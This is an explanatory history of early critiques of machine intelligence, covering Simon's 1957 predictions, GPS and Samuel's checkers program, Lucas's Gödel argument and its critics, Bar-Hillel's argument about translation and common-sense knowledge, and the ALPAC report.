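# Early critiques of machine intelligence and the limits of human-computer combinations

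## Machines, claims and critics between 1957 and 1976

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build computer systems that do things people do by thinking, such as proving theorems, playing games, translating texts and making decisions. Between the late 1950s and the late 1970s, philosophers, linguists, information scientists and computer scientists argued over whether a machine could match human judgement, whether it could ever hold enough knowledge of the world to act sensibly, and whether people should hand over certain decisions even to a machine able to make them. Some writers also asked what a person and a computer could achieve together. In 1960 the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed "man-computer symbiosis", a close cooperation in which each would do what it does best.

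The period begins in November 1957, when Herbert Simon, a social scientist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, announced that thinking machines already existed. It ends in 1976, when Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published *Computer Power and Human Reason*, in which he argued that people should not give computers certain tasks, however capable the computers were.

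Supporters and critics of machine intelligence agreed that computers were good at calculation, which means applying explicit rules to explicit data, as in working out a payroll. They disagreed about judgement, which means reaching a decision by weighing considerations that nobody has reduced to a stated rule, as people usually must when deciding whom to promote. The contrast came from office work as much as from philosophy. *Post-Industrial Engineering* (Mamo, 2011) traces AI research to attempts to automate routine decisions in large organisations.

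### Three working programs

The researchers who hoped to make computers do more than calculate relied on heuristics, rules of thumb that limit the possibilities a program examines, at the risk of missing a good one. "Draw a figure" is a heuristic for geometry students that often helps but doesn't guarantee a solution. Programs needed such rules because the number of possibilities grows exponentially as a problem gets larger or a search goes deeper, a problem known as the combinatorial explosion.

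Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw of the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, worked with Simon on the Logic Theorist, a program that looked for proofs in a formal system. A formal system is a set of symbols with exact rules for deriving some strings of symbols from others. The program's system came from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic. The program dealt with the part of the book on "and", "or", "not" and "if ... then". It proved 38 of 52 theorems by trial and error guided by heuristics. Chauvet (2018) adds in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* that admirers thought its proof of theorem 2.85 more elegant than the book's.

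Simon and Newell stressed that the Logic Theorist discovered proofs. Checking a finished proof would have taken only a simple algorithm, a procedure certain to give the answer. But an algorithm could also find these proofs. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, one of the field's main critics, pointed out in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) that a program by the logician Hao Wang proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes without any heuristics. The Logic Theorist's score is therefore weaker evidence for the power of heuristics than it first seems. Simon and Newell also cared whether the program went about the work as a person would.

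That interest produced the General Problem Solver, or GPS. Newell, Shaw and Simon presented it at a conference in Paris in June 1959, and Computers and Automation (1959) printed their paper the next month. They had asked college students to think aloud while solving logic problems, and built GPS to reproduce the steps the students reported.

GPS worked on any problem that its users could describe as objects and operators. An operator turns one object into another, as a saw turns logs into boards. In chess the objects are positions and the operators are legal moves. In logic the objects are expressions and the operators are rules of inference. The program's main heuristic was means-ends analysis, which runs in a loop:

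1. Compare the present object with the wanted one and find the most important difference.
2. Look up an operator that affects a difference of that kind.
3. Apply the operator. If it does not fit the present object, set up a subgoal of changing the object until it does.
4. Compare again, and repeat until no difference is left.

A small example from logic illustrates the loop. Suppose the program has "if P then Q" and must derive "Q or not-P". The most important difference is the connective, which is "if ... then" in the first expression and "or" in the second. One of GPS's twelve logical operators rewrites "if A then B" as "not-A or B", which gives "not-P or Q". The parts are now in the wrong order, so GPS applies another operator that swaps the two sides of an "or". This produces "Q or not-P" and solves the problem.

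Newell, Shaw and Simon explained GPS's method with the example of a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between what he has and what he wants is one of distance, and a car changes distance. The car won't start because it needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, and he can telephone the shop to say he needs one. GPS never ran this example. Its demonstrations came from symbolic logic and trigonometry, for which they had written down the objects, the operators, the possible differences and their order of importance. They also supplied the table linking differences to operators, though they thought a program could produce that table itself. They called GPS "general" because the same heuristics applied to each new subject once somebody had described the subject in these terms. The description for logic filled about a page, but nobody had written one for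 cars, batteries and repair shops.

GPS also solved puzzles such as the one about missionaries and cannibals crossing a river, and it set the pattern for AI research for almost a decade, according to *Allen Newell*, a memorial notice from National Academies Press. It is less clear how well the program matched human thought. Chauvet describes an "almost perfect match" between its steps and a student's, but Newell and Simon's more careful 1961 account is safer to rely on. They called their evidence "fragmentary" and the program "a rather good first approximation" to a theory of certain kinds of thinking.

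The third program played checkers, the game that the British call draughts. Its author, Arthur Samuel of IBM, worked on it in his spare time. A complete search of the game was out of the question: Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), put it at perhaps 10⁴⁰ choices of move, which would take 10²¹ centuries at three choices every billionth of a second. His program instead looked a few moves ahead, usually at least three, and went further when a capture was pending. It then gave each position at the end of the search a score of the form

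score = c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + ... + cₙxₙ

where each x measures some feature of the board, such as the advantage in pieces, and each c is a weight for the importance of that feature. A king counted for one and a half times as much as an ordinary piece.

The program worked backwards through the tree of moves, assuming that the opponent would always pick the reply worst for the machine, a procedure programmers call minimax. It did not simply choose the move that could lead to the highest score, because the opponent would have to cooperate. If one move allows replies scoring +100 and −7, and another allows replies scoring +4 and +3, the program values the first move at −7 and the second at +3, and plays the second.

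Samuel's main interest was learning, and he tried two methods. In rote learning, the program stored positions from its games together with their scores. When a stored position turned up at the end of a three-move search, its score already reflected three moves of earlier search, so the program in effect searched six moves ahead. In the other method, the program adjusted the weights in its scoring formula as it played, often against itself. Samuel reported that in 8 or 10 hours of play, a computer could learn to beat the person who had written its program. Dreyfus, a critic of the field, granted that the improved program beat a former Connecticut champion.

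This result was awkward for anyone who believed that a computer only gives back what its programmer puts in. Samuel deliberately withheld standard openings and other expert knowledge, but he did supply the rules, the aim of the game, and a list of features that might matter. He noted that if the sign of the piece-advantage term were reversed, the same program would get better and better at losing its pieces.

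### Written rules and adjustable weights

The Logic Theorist and GPS belong to symbolic AI, the main approach of the period, in which programs apply written rules to explicit symbols. Newell and Simon later generalized this approach in the physical symbol system hypothesis, which holds that a physical system for manipulating symbols has everything general intelligence requires, and that general intelligence is impossible without one. They presented the hypothesis in their 1975 Turing Award lecture, published as Newell and Simon (1976).

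The rival approach was the neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights adjusted on examples, not from written rules. In 1957 Frank Rosenblatt of the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory proposed one such device, the perceptron, which was meant to learn to give the same response to all images of one class. He too was optimistic, writing that such devices would ultimately form concepts, translate languages and collate military intelligence. Samuel thought that neural networks should lead to general-purpose learning machines, but the networks that engineers could then build were far smaller than an animal's nervous system. He preferred a program designed for one task, which could work at once but which a programmer would have to rewrite for the next task. His checkers player combined the two approaches, with hand-written rules for search and learned weights for scoring.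 In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple perceptrons could not compute certain functions, and their book helped direct most of the funding and posts to symbolic AI.

People now most often try out the old arguments on large language models, which descend from the losing side. A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then usually trained further to follow instructions. An argument from the 1960s that depends on the weakness of written rules may not apply to such a system, but one that depends on the nature of digital computers does, since large language models run on them.

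### What Simon claimed in 1957

Simon made his announcement on 14 November 1957 at the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Operations research applies mathematics to running organisations, for example to scheduling production. The text, which Simon wrote with Newell, appeared as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958).

Their argument began with a limit of their audience's methods. A well-structured problem can be stated explicitly in numbers and solved with known and practicable techniques. In the extracts reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), Simon said that most executive decisions are nothing like this. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy has to find words rather than numbers, and nobody has a formula for the quality of a school system. Such ill-structured problems were still left to experienced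 managers and their "judgment and intuition". Simon said heuristic programs would change that, because "intuition, insight, and learning are no longer exclusive possessions of humans".

He admitted that successful examples were "still very few". Besides the Logic Theorist he could point to a program that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, another that designed small electric motors to a customer's specification, and a computer at the University of Illinois that composed music by the rules of Renaissance counterpoint. From these he drew four predictions, all to come true within ten years:

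1. A digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing.
2. A digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Psychologists would state most of their theories as computer programs, or as qualitative descriptions of what such programs are like.

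The predictions differ in how easy they are to check. A chess title is a matter of record, but people would have to judge what counts as "important" or as having "aesthetic value." The prediction about psychology is about what psychologists would write, so it could come true without any machine becoming more capable.

Simon then made a much wider claim, that the world now contained "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He said their abilities would grow until, "in a visible future", they could handle the same range of problems to which people had applied the human mind. The predictions had a deadline of November 1967, but the wider claim had no date, so missing the deadline could embarrass its authors without refuting that claim.

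### The critics

Seven critics recur in the dispute. They came from different professions and did not form a school.

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was a philosopher and logician in Jerusalem who had himself worked on machine translation at MIT. In 1960 he attacked the claim that fully automatic, high-quality translation was close. The same year Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, went after a more comfortable belief, that a machine must stay under its makers' control because they built it. Samuel's program gave him a case in point, and the Chessprogramming wiki records that Wiener referred to it in his 1964 book *God & Golem, Inc.*

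Mortimer Taube indexed and retrieved documents for a living, first as a librarian and then as head of an information company. His *Computers and Common Sense* (1961) disputed the claim that machines could translate, learn or think in the sense that people do. John Lucas, who taught philosophy at Oxford, used a theorem of mathematical logic to argue in 1961 that no machine could be a complete model of the mind.

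Dreyfus, who taught philosophy at MIT, disputed the belief that a digital computer program could reproduce any intelligent activity, and he opened his paper with Simon's four predictions. RAND, where Newell and Shaw had developed their programs, published the paper. James Lighthill, a British applied mathematician, reviewed AI in 1973 for the Science Research Council, which paid for much of the British work, and concluded that research towards general-purpose machine intelligence was not living up to its promises. Weizenbaum had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist's side of a conversation, and he was dismayed by how seriously people took it. He argued that some tasks a computer can do should not be given to one.

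### Three kinds of claim

These critics made at least three different claims, but their opponents often answered them as if they had all said the same thing. Dreyfus complained that writers on both sides failed to say what sort of machine they meant.

Some critiques claim that no machine can do a particular thing. Lucas, for example, held that for any consistent machine able to do arithmetic, there is a truth that the machine cannot prove and a human mind can see. The claim covers every machine that anyone might ever build, so it depends on the reasoning behind it, and the poor performance of a particular program lends it little support.

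Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into four areas and held that programs for digital computers could master only two of them. Progress in the others would have to await "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the human brain was the only existing prototype. This allows for an intelligent machine of some other design. If a neural network running on a digital computer did what Dreyfus had ruled out, it would refute his claim about digital computers, but not a narrower claim about hand-written rules. Simon (1973) took the opposing view, arguing that no real boundary separates well-structured from ill-structured problems and that AI would need no new and unknown kind of process to deal with ill-structured ones.

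Weizenbaum objected to replacing human psychotherapists with computers, however well the computers did the job, because he thought patients were owed the understanding of another person. Someone could accept this objection and still believe all of Simon's predictions, or reject both.

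## Whether thinking can be reduced to a formal procedure

A digital computer carries out formal procedures: it changes symbols according to exact rules, whatever the symbols stand for. Anyone who believes that a computer could think as people do must therefore believe that such a procedure could match human thinking. In 1961, Taube argued that nobody had produced good evidence for this belief, and Lucas claimed that he could prove it false.

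### Taube's demand for evidence

Taube had a doctorate in philosophy from Berkeley and had developed coordinate indexing, a forerunner of modern document retrieval. In *Computers and Common Sense*, Taube (1961) examined the evidence that thinking machines existed or ever would. He mainly objected to accepting explanations merely because they could be true. *Mortimer Taube's Critique of AI* (Bardi, 2024) quotes his warning that once scientists do this, "science becomes indistinguishable from superstition". By this standard, the fact that a brain could be a computer is no reason to think that it is one.

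Taube also drew a positive reason for doubt from his view of meaning. He held that the meaning of "This stone is grey", which seems to state one plain fact, includes a background of things that the stone is not. Logicians leave out this background to study the form of the sentence. Taube did not object to this method, but he called it the "basic error of formalism" to treat what remained as the whole of the original.

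Taube applied this to translation and chess, both common examples at the time. Jahoda (1962) summarised both arguments in *Machine Translation*, a review for librarians. Mechanical translation requires that each language can be broken into formal elements and that these match one to one between the two languages, and Taube denied both. On chess, he distinguished learning the rules, which anyone can write down, from learning to play well, which he thought no machine could do. He estimated that a formal treatment of a forty-move game would need 10¹²⁰ instructions.

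Taube's chess argument was weak even in 1961. He treated the lack of a formula for good play as if it ruled out a formula for learning. Nobody had written down how to play checkers well, and Samuel's checkers program had no list of instructions for every position. But Samuel had written a procedure that improved the program's play by adjusting the weights in a scoring formula.

Taube's attack on the General Problem Solver (GPS) was stronger. According to Bardi, he considered the claims made for GPS a flagrant case of scientific overreach, because its abstract rules worked in controlled settings and had little to do with the way people solve problems in context. Taube had a point about the word "general", since GPS could start on a new subject only after people had described it in the program's terms. His claim that the program had little to do with human problem solving is less convincing,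 because its designers had modelled it on students working through problems, though they claimed only a rough fit.

Taube also feared that inflated promises would draw public money away from more pressing needs. This objection doesn't depend on whether thinking machines are possible, because a grant based on an untested claim is a gamble even if the claim later proves true.

Taube expected his book to be poorly received, and wrote that critics of science were likely to be pilloried or, worse, disregarded. Jahoda found the book interesting and often amusing, and predicted that it would stimulate work on the problems, but its tone made him doubt Taube's detachment. He also noted that librarians could read it simply as reassurance that computers would not take their jobs. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, agreed with Taube that science should face the same kind of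 criticism as the arts. Garvey (2021), in *New Article on History of AI Criticism*, a notice of his own study of Taube, called the book "mostly forgotten" and argued that much of its criticism still applied. He also thought Taube's position was unusual, because Taube worked in information processing himself and criticised AI on behalf of the public.

Jahoda's summary also shows the main gap in the book. Taube concluded that machines could not translate or learn from the fact that attempts to express language and learning as rules had failed and seemed likely to keep failing, but such failures don't prove that the task is impossible. Taube's own rule counts against him, because the mere possibility that thinking is not a formal procedure is no evidence that it isn't one. Taube needed a proof, and Lucas thought he had found one in mathematical logic.

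### Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic (the whole numbers with addition and multiplication) fails to prove at least one true sentence of arithmetic. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial.

The Princeton philosopher Paul Benacerraf sketched the construction in *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967, reprinted 2003). Gödel gave a code number to every formula and to every sequence of formulas. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so "m is the code of a proof of the formula with code n" describes a relation between two numbers, and arithmetic can express it. Call this relation B(m, n). Gödel then built a sentence G, with code number g, that has the form

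for every number x, not B(x, g)

G is a statement about numbers, but when decoded it means that the system contains no proof of G. Suppose the system did prove G. Some number k would then be the code of that proof, and the system could establish B(k, g) by calculation. But according to G, no number has this relation to g, so the system would have proved a contradiction. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, and since this is what G means, G is true.

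Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, turned the theorem into an argument about minds:

1. A machine has a limited number of kinds of operation and of built-in assumptions. Anyone with enough time and paper could write the assumptions as axioms and the operations as rules of inference. Whatever the machine can produce as true is then a theorem of the resulting formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, its system has a Gödel sentence G.
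3. The machine cannot produce G as true.
4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
5. The person is therefore not equivalent to the machine. The same reasoning works against any machine that anyone specifies, so no machine can be an adequate model of the mind.

Lucas allowed the machine a randomizing device, provided that it chose only among permitted operations. He also conceded that people could build a machine to simulate any particular piece of intelligent behaviour, and that machines might do better than people in nearly every respect. To show that a mind and a machine are not the same, he needed only one thing that the mind can do and the machine cannot.

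An engineer cannot repair the machine by adding G to its axioms, because this produces a different machine with a Gödel sentence of its own. Lucas considered a machine that automatically adds its Gödel sentences without end, and found that it has the same defect, because some finite rule must generate the endless list and Gödel's method applies to the system that includes the rule.

Alan Turing, the British mathematician whose work underlies the theory of computing, had discussed the objection in 1950. He remarked that a person who catches one machine out in this way has scored a "petty triumph" over that machine, not over all machines at once. Lucas agreed but thought the remark irrelevant, because if a mind is a machine, it must be some particular machine. He compared the dispute to a game in which his opponent first names the machine that the mind is supposed to be, and Lucas then finds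 something that this machine cannot do.

The philosopher C. Whiteley replied in *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962) that Lucas's argument looked like "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". He applied the same reasoning to Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. If he can't consistently assert it, the sentence is true, and other people can see that it is. Yet nobody would conclude that other people have a kind of mind that Lucas lacks. Whiteley's sentence is in English rather than arithmetic, so it doesn't reproduce Gödel's result, but it suggests that being unable to assert a truth about oneself is not unique to machines.

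### Whether a person can see that the sentence is true

Most of the dispute has been about step 4, the claim that a person can see that G is true. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam made the main objection to Lucas in conversation and published a version of it in 1960. Gödel proved only that if the system is consistent, then G is true. The machine can prove this too, because Gödel's reasoning can be carried out inside the system. Proving G itself requires the further premise that the system is consistent. The machine cannot prove that premise, because by Gödel's second theorem a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. To do better than the machine, a person must know that the system is consistent.

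A person may well know that a small system is consistent. Lucas pointed out that Gerhard Gentzen had proved the consistency of elementary number theory using methods from outside it. But a system equivalent to a human mind would be enormously complicated, and Lucas admitted there is no general method for proving consistency.

*Satan stultified* (Lucas, 1968, reprinted 2003) sets out Putnam's point that "I can see that, if the system is consistent, G is true" does not imply "if the system is consistent, I can see that G is true". For example, I can see that if a sealed envelope holds a winning lottery ticket, I am rich. Even if it does hold one, I can't see that I am rich until I open it.

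Lucas answered that his opponent supplies the missing premise that the machine is consistent. Anyone who claims that Lucas is equivalent to a certain machine must grant this, since an inconsistent machine would prove everything and so be nothing like him. Lucas could also ask whether the machine proves G. If the opponent answers yes, the machine is inconsistent and is not a model of Lucas. If the opponent answers no, the machine is consistent, because there is something it cannot prove. G is therefore true, and Lucas has seen a truth that the machine cannot prove.

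This works against an opponent who can answer the question. But someone might have good evidence from biology that a brain works like a certain machine without knowing whether the machine, or Lucas, is consistent. The borrowed premise also doesn't distinguish Lucas from the machine. A machine given the premise "this system is consistent" can derive G too, because it already has the conditional. Lucas would say that the premise has turned it into a different machine, but the opponent's assurance has also given Lucas something he didn't have before.

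Putnam also suggested that people might be inconsistent machines, to which Gödel's theorem would not apply. Lucas replied that people are fallible rather than inconsistent. In ordinary logic, a system with a contradiction can prove every statement, but people won't say just anything, and they withdraw one of two conflicting beliefs when they notice the conflict. He added that we must assume our own consistency to think at all.

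However, an assumption may be unavoidable and still false. Lucas mentioned naive set theory, which seemed like common sense until it turned out to be inconsistent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* notes that in some logics a contradiction does not imply every statement, so a person could hold inconsistent beliefs and still reject some statements.

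The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989 and 1994. He tried to set mistakes aside by counting only what mathematicians regard as "unassailably" true. The computer scientist Drew McDermott found this too vague and recalled the four-colour problem, which asks whether four colours are always enough to give neighbouring countries on a map different colours. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and eleven years passed before Percy Heawood found that it was wrong.

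### Whether a person could know which machine he is

Benacerraf granted Lucas more than Putnam did. He supposed that whatever he could prove was true, and asked what Gödel's theorems would then imply. He used the term "Turing machine", which means a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. In simplified form, he made these assumptions about some Turing machine M:

- I can prove that M contains basic arithmetic.
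- I can prove that everything M proves follows from things that I can prove.
- M can prove everything that I can prove.

Together they lead to a contradiction. Everything I can prove is true, so no contradiction follows from it, and I have just proved this. If I can also prove that M's theorems follow from what I can prove, then I can prove that M is consistent. M can prove everything I can, so M proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, M must then be inconsistent. But M's theorems follow from what I can prove, so a contradiction also follows from what I can prove, which the first step ruled out.

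At least one assumption must therefore be false. Lucas rejected the assumption that M can prove everything he can. But Gödel's theorems rule out only the combination of assumptions. M may be able to prove everything Lucas can, while Lucas is unable to prove the necessary facts about M. Benacerraf concluded that "if I am a Turing machine, then perhaps I cannot ascertain which one".

He had a practical reason for taking this possibility seriously. To write down a machine's Gödel sentence, one needs its program. Someone who can only watch the machine's output may never work out the program, and a person is in much the same position with his own brain. Even if he were given the right program, he would still have to prove that it never leads to a falsehood.

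Lucas thought this left his opponent with nothing informative to say. If the opponent says "You are a machine" and, when asked which one, can only answer "the one that you are", he has not identified a machine. Lucas also accused him of a logical fault, because he holds that some program represents Lucas even though, for each particular program, there is an argument that it does not.

Neither reply seems to me sufficient.

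Biologists could find that the brain works by computable processes without being able to write out the program. That would still be worth knowing, just as it is worth a detective's knowing that one of forty passengers is the thief before he can name which one. The charge of a logical fault assumes that Lucas could produce an argument against each program, including the right one if there is one. Benacerraf argued that Lucas might be unable to do so for the right program.

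Lucas later answered that other mathematicians, and computers, could help him find the Gödel sentence of a very complicated system. Their help would make the sentence easier to write down, but it would not help him prove that the system is consistent.

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded more cautiously from his theorem that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems it can never solve. Koellner describes the second possibility as mathematical truth outstripping "the idealized human mind". Lucas believed that Gödel privately rejected that possibility, but the theorem doesn't exclude it. Raatikainen lists many logicians and philosophers who dispute Lucas's argument, and Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, observes that no proof that thinking is beyond computation has won general acceptance. Lucas answers every standard objection, but his answers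 depend on knowing that a system as complicated as a mind is consistent, and he never showed how anyone could know that.

### What machines have proved since

Simon predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem by 1967, but none did. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check far more cases than they could have checked by hand. The theorem was important, but it was first proposed in the nineteenth century, and Appel and Haken devised the strategy of the proof.

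The proof of the Robbins conjecture came closer to what Simon had described. The conjecture, open since the 1930s, was that a certain short set of axioms is enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In 1996 a program written by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory proved it. People had again supplied the question, and the answer mattered mostly to specialists. If the result still counts as important, Simon's prediction came true twenty-nine years late.

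None of this refutes Lucas's claim that no machine could produce its own Gödel sentence as true, since neither a proof about maps nor one about Boolean algebra tests it. McCune's program derived its result from axioms by fixed rules, and Lucas never denied that machines could do that, even better than people. The missed deadline does not support him either, because his argument covers every possible machine, and the failure of the programs of the 1960s does not show that later ones must fail.

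Large language models raise a difficulty for Lucas's argument, regardless of how well they do mathematics. Such a model will readily write that a given Gödel sentence is true, and it will sometimes write things that are false. Turing had seen the importance of error in 1948. In a passage quoted in Copeland's *The Mathematical Objection*, he wrote that the limit Gödel's theorem places on machines applies on the condition that one is "not willing to tolerate an occasional wrong result". When a machine produces a statement as true, Lucas counts that statement as a theorem of the machine's formal system. On that count, a model that contradicts itself corresponds to an inconsistent system, and Gödel's theorem sets no limit on what it can assert.

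Lucas could reply that Gödel's theorem still applies to a machine that corrects its mistakes, because only the corrected output should count. But he defended human consistency in the same way, by setting people's mistakes aside. To distinguish people from such a machine, he would have to show that people's corrected beliefs are consistent and that people can know this, which is the premise Putnam had asked him for.

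## Whether a machine can know enough about the world

Lucas had looked for a mathematical truth that a person can see but a machine cannot prove. Bar-Hillel used an everyday sentence about a toy box. He argued that a computer could not translate it reliably because the computer lacked common-sense knowledge, the unstated facts about the world that people use to understand speech and act sensibly.

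In June 1952 Bar-Hillel was, by his own account, probably the only person who spent more than half his working time on machine translation. He estimated that by the end of 1958 between 200 and 250 people worked on it full time, and that spending for the year was about three million dollars. He visited most of the American research centres that autumn, and in his *Report on the State of Machine Translation in the United States* (1959) he told the US Office of Naval Research that fully automatic, high-quality translation was an unreasonable aim. A revised survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), reached a wider public.

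### The box and the pen

Bar-Hillel made the argument in a few pages at the end of the survey, titled *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). In his example, a boy called John looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen". Bar-Hillel assumed for simplicity that "pen" can mean only a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Other languages are very unlikely to have one word for both, so a translator must choose between the two meanings.

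Readers pick the playpen without noticing that they had a choice. Spelled out, their reasoning might go like this:

1. An object inside another is smaller than the thing that holds it.
2. A toy box is far bigger than a writing pen, so it cannot be inside one.
3. A toy box is smaller than a playpen, so it can be inside one.
4. The story describes ordinary circumstances, so the usual sizes apply.

None of this is in the story. Bar-Hillel mentioned the sizes and the ordinary circumstances but left out the first step, presumably because it was too obvious to state, and that omission tends to support his point.

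Many researchers hoped that neighbouring words would settle such cases. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum did much to start the field, had suggested looking at N words on either side of an ambiguous word, and thought that a large enough N would always settle its meaning. Bar-Hillel replied that this holds only for intelligent readers, who also draw on their own knowledge. Suppose a program translates "pen" into French as *plume*, the writing tool, whenever "inkstand" is nearby. It gets "The pen was in the inkstand" right, but it gets "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong, where "pen" means an enclosure, although the two sentences contain the same words.

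His colleagues usually asked why they could not simply give the machine the missing facts. He answered that the machine would then need a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". He wrote that the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on without end.

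Bar-Hillel's example of the chairs is a poor argument against an encyclopedia. The other facts in it follow from one stored fact and the rules of arithmetic, so a finite store could be enough. Bar-Hillel himself said that people infer such facts instead of remembering them, and he allowed that a machine might do the same. His real objection was that nobody had seriously proposed a way to make a machine draw these inferences when a person would. That was a fair description of the field in 1960, but, like much of Taube's case, it doesn't show that no such method is possible.

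### What Bar-Hillel ruled out

Bar-Hillel ruled out translation that is both fully automatic and as good as the work of an average qualified translator. He knew that qualified translators make mistakes, so his standard was not perfection. He thought either goal could be achieved without the other. A machine could produce rough translations on its own that would be good enough for many purposes. Where readers needed high quality, he recommended that a human post-editor correct the machine's output.

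He did not know how often sentences like his occurred, and was willing to believe that a whole scientific article might contain none. An occasional one was enough for his argument, because nobody knows in advance where it will appear, so an editor has to check everything.

Bar-Hillel also warned against measuring progress by the number of possibilities that a program eliminates. A Russian sentence of twenty words might have tens of thousands of possible English renderings. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three choices for each of the other four, only 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 renderings remain. But the remaining choices are the hard ones, so the job is less complete than it looks. He expected the last 20% of the work to take many times the effort of the first 80%, and a few per cent to remain impossible.

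Bar-Hillel's statements about the future do not quite fit together. He called the aim unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether", and said that no "existing or imaginable program" could settle the meaning of "pen". Yet in the same survey he wrote that a machine could not translate consistently well unless it could learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word". That leaves open the possibility that a learning machine could succeed, which the word "imaginable" seems to rule out. Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that he was among those quite certain that unaided machines would never approach qualified translators, even on scientific texts. Oettinger (1963), a leading researcher at Harvard, agreed with the main outlines of his critique.

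### The ALPAC report

The US Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation had funded machine translation for about a decade. In October 1963 the Foundation's director, on behalf of all three, asked the National Academy of Sciences to form a committee to advise them. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC, first met in April 1964 under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Its members included Oettinger and David Hays of RAND. Hutchins (1996) notes in *ALPAC*, a history of the committee's report, that both had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with its progress.

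The committee judged the research by its practical value, because the agencies had paid for most of it for that reason. Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), defined machine translation as using an algorithm to produce a useful translation of a source text, without human translation or editing. By this definition, nobody had yet translated general scientific text by machine. In 1962, after eight years of work, the project at Georgetown University had turned to human editors to correct the machine's output. The edited translations took slightly longer to produce and cost more than ordinary human translations.

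To assess the quality of machine translation, ALPAC cited tests in which people read Russian physics papers in English. Compared with readers of human translations, readers of unedited machine output were 10% less accurate and 21% slower, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Post-editing narrowed these gaps to 3%, 11% and 13%.

John Carroll, a psychologist on the committee, ran his own experiment comparing three human and three machine translations of a Russian book about machines and thought. Eighteen Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian and eighteen English speakers who read scientific Russian rated single sentences on nine-point scales. They rated intelligibility from the translation alone. To measure faithfulness, they read the translation and then rated how much the original added to their understanding, so a high score meant an unfaithful translation. The undergraduates used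 a careful English version in place of the original. Carroll found that the average reader spent twice as long on unedited machine output as on a human translation.

ALPAC also printed four systems' translations of the same article on space biology. Many of the mistakes were of the kind Bar-Hillel had described. One program wrote "cages of different fabrics" where another had "the cells of the different tissues". Guinea pigs became "maritime piglets". In a list of seeds, between peas and pines, two programs gave "onion/bow" because one Russian word means both, though anyone who knows what a seed is would choose "onion".

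The machines did not save time either. The Air Force's Foreign Technology Division, which post-edited its machine output, took 109 days over an average document, largely because of queues, editing and production. The Joint Publications Research Service, which gave government work to part-time translators, guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days. For costs, the committee imagined an agency that needed 11 million Russian words a year, and offered these estimates "with diffidence":

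| Method | Quality | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| In-house translators | Good | $440,000 |
| Contract translators | Fair to good | $350,000 |
| Joint Publications Research Service | Fair | $240,000 |
| Unedited machine output | Unsatisfactory | $80,000 or more |
| Post-edited machine output | Fair | $400,000 |
| Translators with machine aids | Excellent | $310,000 |

Unedited output was so cheap that it might have been worth having despite its faults. ALPAC therefore worked out when slower reading would cancel the saving. The saving S on 1,000 words is

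S = H − M − WN(m − h)

where H and M are the costs of human and machine translation, W is the cost of an hour of a reader's time, N is the number of readers, and m and h are the hours that each reader needs for the machine and human versions. The committee put H at $21.60, M at $7.63, W at $10, m at 0.16 and h at 0.08, which gives

S = 13.97 − 0.80N

Machine translation saves $13.17 when a translation has one reader but loses money when it has eighteen. One agency distributed 175 copies of about nine-tenths of its translations, so machine translation would seem to lose money there if everyone who received a copy read it. But the committee itself recommended guarding against translations that nobody reads.

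ALPAC found no shortage of translators and saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". Its nine recommendations covered topics such as measuring quality, reducing delays, speeding up human translation and giving translators better glossaries. None called for more research on fully automatic translation. In a separate statement, Pierce asked for $2.5 million to $3 million a year for computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, because he feared the agencies would stop funding it too.

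Nelson (1967), reporting the conclusions in *Science*, announced a victory for "plain untransistorized man". According to Hutchins, the committee's report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years and made an interest in the field almost shameful. He adds that people sometimes exaggerate its effect. Georgetown had received no money since 1963, and groups at Wayne State University and the University of Texas carried on into the 1970s. He also faults the committee for considering only the American government's need for Russian, and for comparing systems translating unprepared text with a 1954 demonstration built for a few chosen sentences.

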